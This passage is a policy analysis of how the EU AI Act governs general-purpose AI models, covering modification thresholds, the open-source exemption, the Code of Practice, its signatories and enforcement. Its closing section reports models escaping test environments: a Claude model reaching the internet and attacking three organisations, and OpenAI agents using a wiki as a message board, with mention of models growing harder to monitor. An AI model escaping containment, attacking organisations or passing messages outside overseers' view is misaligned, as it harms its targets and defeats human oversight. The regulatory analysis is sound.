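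Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because the Act defines GPAI models by their breadth and because the second method's results depend heavily on the choice of questions. They regard setting a threshold as a policy decision and do not set one for either method.

They also accept that regulators may want a proxy that is easier to measure, and they list several, including compute, cost, and the amount and variety of data. But they found that linking such proxies to changes in behaviour requires experiments. Some fine-tuning methods need less compute than others, and adding knowledge or skills to a model is much harder than removing them. Compute does not apply as a measure of quantisation, which can still degrade a model. They propose testing each common method at different strengths on several models, and setting a compute threshold only if compute predicts the change in ability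 scores. The Commission has published no such experiments for the one-third figure, which it bases on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will change the model significantly.

### Small modifications with large effects

The more serious objection is that a modification can use little compute and still make a model more dangerous. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check on whether the modification creates new risks or amplifies old ones. They give two examples, both of which would need far less than a third of the original compute. In one, a model is fine-tuned on data that includes several news reports of misconduct at one organisation, and then falsely accuses someone who works there of a crime. In the other, a model gives harmful advice in sensitive conversations because its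 further training left out psychological warning signs.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises Hacker and Holweg's distinction between substantial and insubstantial modifications to a model. They treat system prompts, minor fine-tuning and retrieval (giving the model documents to consult) as insubstantial. Substantial modifications include heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). Jailbreaking may involve no training, in which case a compute threshold cannot detect it.

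Measuring abilities would not fully solve this problem either. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a modification can change what a model tends to do, and therefore its risks, without changing its abilities. They leave measuring these propensities to future work. Consequence scanning addresses risk directly, but it requires judgement from every small company that fine-tunes a model, whereas most of them can use the compute rule to rule themselves out with one multiplication.

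The European Commission replies that the rule is "primarily forward-looking". It accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion now, expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute, and says that its approach may change. This explains why the threshold is so high, but it does not answer the objection about modifications that use little compute. The AI Office was more candid in the April draft, where it stated its assumption that no downstream modification yet significantly changed systemic risk. The final guidelines omit that sentence.

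Because the criterion is indicative, the Commission could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. But in its FAQ, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on the FAQ would have reason to complain if the Commission later took the broader view.

### The open-source exemption

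The open-source exemption frees providers from the documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from having to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

A model counts as open-source under the Act only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, so publishing a model's weights is not enough to make it open-source under the Act. A licence may require users to credit the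 developer or share modified versions on the same terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

The provider must not make money from access to the model. Charging commercial users while academics use it free counts as monetisation, and so does offering the model only on the provider's own website with paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access also counts, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing from it commercially. Optional paid support and premium versions are acceptable. The stricter April draft treated paid technical support as monetisation except between very small businesses.

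The provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system.

### Notifying and contesting systemic risk

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate compute before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run. This means the two weeks can begin before the model exists. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider made it.

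A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting training compute, because later training is part of the same model and adds to its total. An update can therefore move a model into the higher tier long after its release. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk in its notification, but it bears the burden of proof. Its main argument will be that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It should support this with benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, data and training techniques. The Commission will also consider how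 far the model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Because the model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, the argument should become easier to make for models just above the threshold as the leading models improve.

A provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

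A provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk tier by citing safeguards it has built or plans to build. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate, and the safeguards count towards that duty. If safeguards exempted a model from the tier, a provider could avoid the rules that require it to reduce the risks just by promising to reduce them, and the Commission could no longer check whether the safeguards worked.

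## Showing compliance: the Code, its signatories and enforcement

Providers must be able to show the AI Office that they perform their duties, and the Code of Practice gives them a ready-made way to do so. The final text contains 40 measures in three chapters, by the count of the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for those in the systemic-risk tier.

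The Code relies on the Act's definition of a GPAI model and has no test of its own, so a company has to turn to the guidelines to find out whether it needs the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a "potential future provider" may also sign, so the list of signatories may include companies that don't have a GPAI model.

### What each chapter asks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) centres on the Model Documentation Form, a template it presents as an easy way to compile the information that Article 53 requires. A signatory completes the form before releasing a model, updates it when the model changes, and keeps it for at least ten years. The form covers the model's licence, architecture, size, intended uses, training method and data sources, as well as the energy used and an estimate of the training compute,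 on which the model's classification largely depends.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks which items are for companies that build on the model and which are for the AI Office or national authorities. Providers should offer these companies their items without waiting for a request, and have 14 days to answer further questions. The authorities receive their items only on request, and must state a legal basis and a purpose. Free and open-source models need no form unless they are in the systemic-risk tier.

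The copyright chapter has no such exception. The first of its five measures requires a written copyright policy. A signatory's web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, may not get around paywalls, must skip sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and must obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The signatory must also take technical steps to stop its model from producing infringing copies, forbid infringing uses in its terms, and name a contact for complaints from rights holders. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) points out that following the chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts.

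Neither chapter covers the public summary of training content. The Act requires the summary separately, and the Commission has issued a template for it. A provider can therefore follow both chapters and still breach Article 53 by not publishing the summary.

The safety and security chapter is by far the longest. It requires a provider to write a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has reached the systemic-risk tier, and at least two weeks before release. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, so the framework can be due during training. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

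The provider then takes each model through a cycle:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It describes how each harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
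3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it defined in advance, including at least one tier that none of its models has reached. It adds a safety margin because, for example, testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts the model or withdraws it, and then assesses the risk again.

The provider reports the outcome to the AI Office in a Model Report before release. It defines its own risk tiers and has to justify them. The Code sets no common level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so two companies could both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

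After release, the provider monitors how people use the model. It also gives independent evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards, unless other models on the market are as safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. For example, it is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

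Parts of the chapter have needed further interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on one of the chapter's commitments. That commitment divides responsibility for systemic risk within a company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report adds a detailed checklist because providers most needed clarification on this division.

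### Signing or finding another way

The main benefit of signing is more predictable enforcement. For signatories, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, so they know in advance what the AI Office will check. The AI Office also said it would initially treat signatories that had not yet put everything in place, such as the cybersecurity measures, as acting in good faith. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. This could lower the amount, though the Act does not guarantee any particular reduction.

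However, the final safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), keeps the third draft's warning that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

*AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had confirmed a provider may sign individual chapters of the Code, but cannot then rely on the ones it left out. A provider without a systemic-risk model may volunteer for the safety chapter if it specifies which of its models the chapter will cover. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign again if the text changes.

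A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties, but it must report its measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code one by one. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

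### Who signed

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 26 signatories when the duties began to apply in August 2025. Later versions show that the list grew and then shrank.

| Date of the list | Signatories | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 | – | – |
| April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |

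The European Commission still listed the same 21 signatories in September 2026. Eight of the original 26 had gone and three others had joined. The 18 original signatories still listed are Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer. Most of the removals came between April and 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began. The Commission's page does not give reasons for the removals or show whether each company withdrew or the Commission removed it.

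xAI, the developer of Grok, has stood apart from the main list throughout, because it signed only the safety and security chapter. In a post on X, it said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code very harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Google signed the whole Code, but Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company, Alphabet, remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", Kroet reports in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In his blog post, Walker objected in particular to departures from existing copyright law, steps that could delay approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

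Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, the day the Commission issued the guidelines. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that Meta wouldn't sign because the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would hold back both advanced models in Europe and the companies hoping to build on them. The Commission does list Meta as a signatory of a separate 2026 code on AI-generated content.

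No large Chinese developer appears on any of the lists. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as companies that have not signed, but does not give their reasons. Any of them that places a GPAI model on the EU market must meet the Act's obligations whether or not it has signed.

In the official response to Meta's main charge, quoted by Paul, Weiss, the Code helps providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Legally this is right, because nobody has to sign. But the Code is much more specific than the Act. For example, Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but has no provision on giving outside evaluators free access or letting them publish within 30 business days. A signatory accepts these details, and a company that refuses to sign may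 have to explain in its gap analysis why its own measures are good enough. The claim that the Code imposes no additional burdens is therefore harder to defend than the claim that it creates no new obligations.

### From cooperation to enforcement

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about a model's real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The meeting also covered web crawling and how rights holders can opt out of it.

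The AI Office's enforcement powers began two weeks later, on 2 August. The Commission can now demand documents and information, evaluate models itself or through others, and order a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that a structured dialogue usually comes before such an order, and that the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers during it binding. The maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million applies to breaches of the duties, to false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, and to refusals of access to a model.

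Older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This includes some above the systemic-risk threshold, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, concludes from them that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for GPAI and for systemic risk. In his reading, it also expects them to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers in the systemic-risk tier received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. A company that has never estimated its training compute would struggle to answer, and a wrong answer can itself lead to a fine.

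The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but not all, because the Commission was already in close contact with several. The safety questions concerned how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

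A second set of questions, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had approached developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered its informal questions. Only 21 companies had signed the whole Code by then, and xAI had signed one chapter. At least nine recipients had therefore signed nothing, so the AI Office was evidently looking well beyond the signatories. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and then fine the company for failing to reply.

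### OpenAI and Anthropic

Enforcement soon turned to two of the Code's most prominent signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission acknowledged receiving a report of that incident, but a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and, as Cornelißen notes, OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

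dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had formally asked both companies for information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's further questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

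Uuk's newsletter also covers an open letter in which The Future Society, two other organisations, two Members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about themselves, including their use of compute. Such checks matter directly to the definition because both compute thresholds depend on the provider's own estimate.

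*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had announced no formal proceedings against either company.

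Any investigation would have to address the Act's research exemption, because the incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed this coverage. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

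The Commission's own documents give this approach some support. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, long before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the safety chapter, which commits them to continue developing a model, as well as to release it, only if they judge its risks acceptable. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. The argument is strongest for models that the companies had already placed on the EU market or later released there. For a model that was never released, the Commission would first have to show that the Act applied to it.
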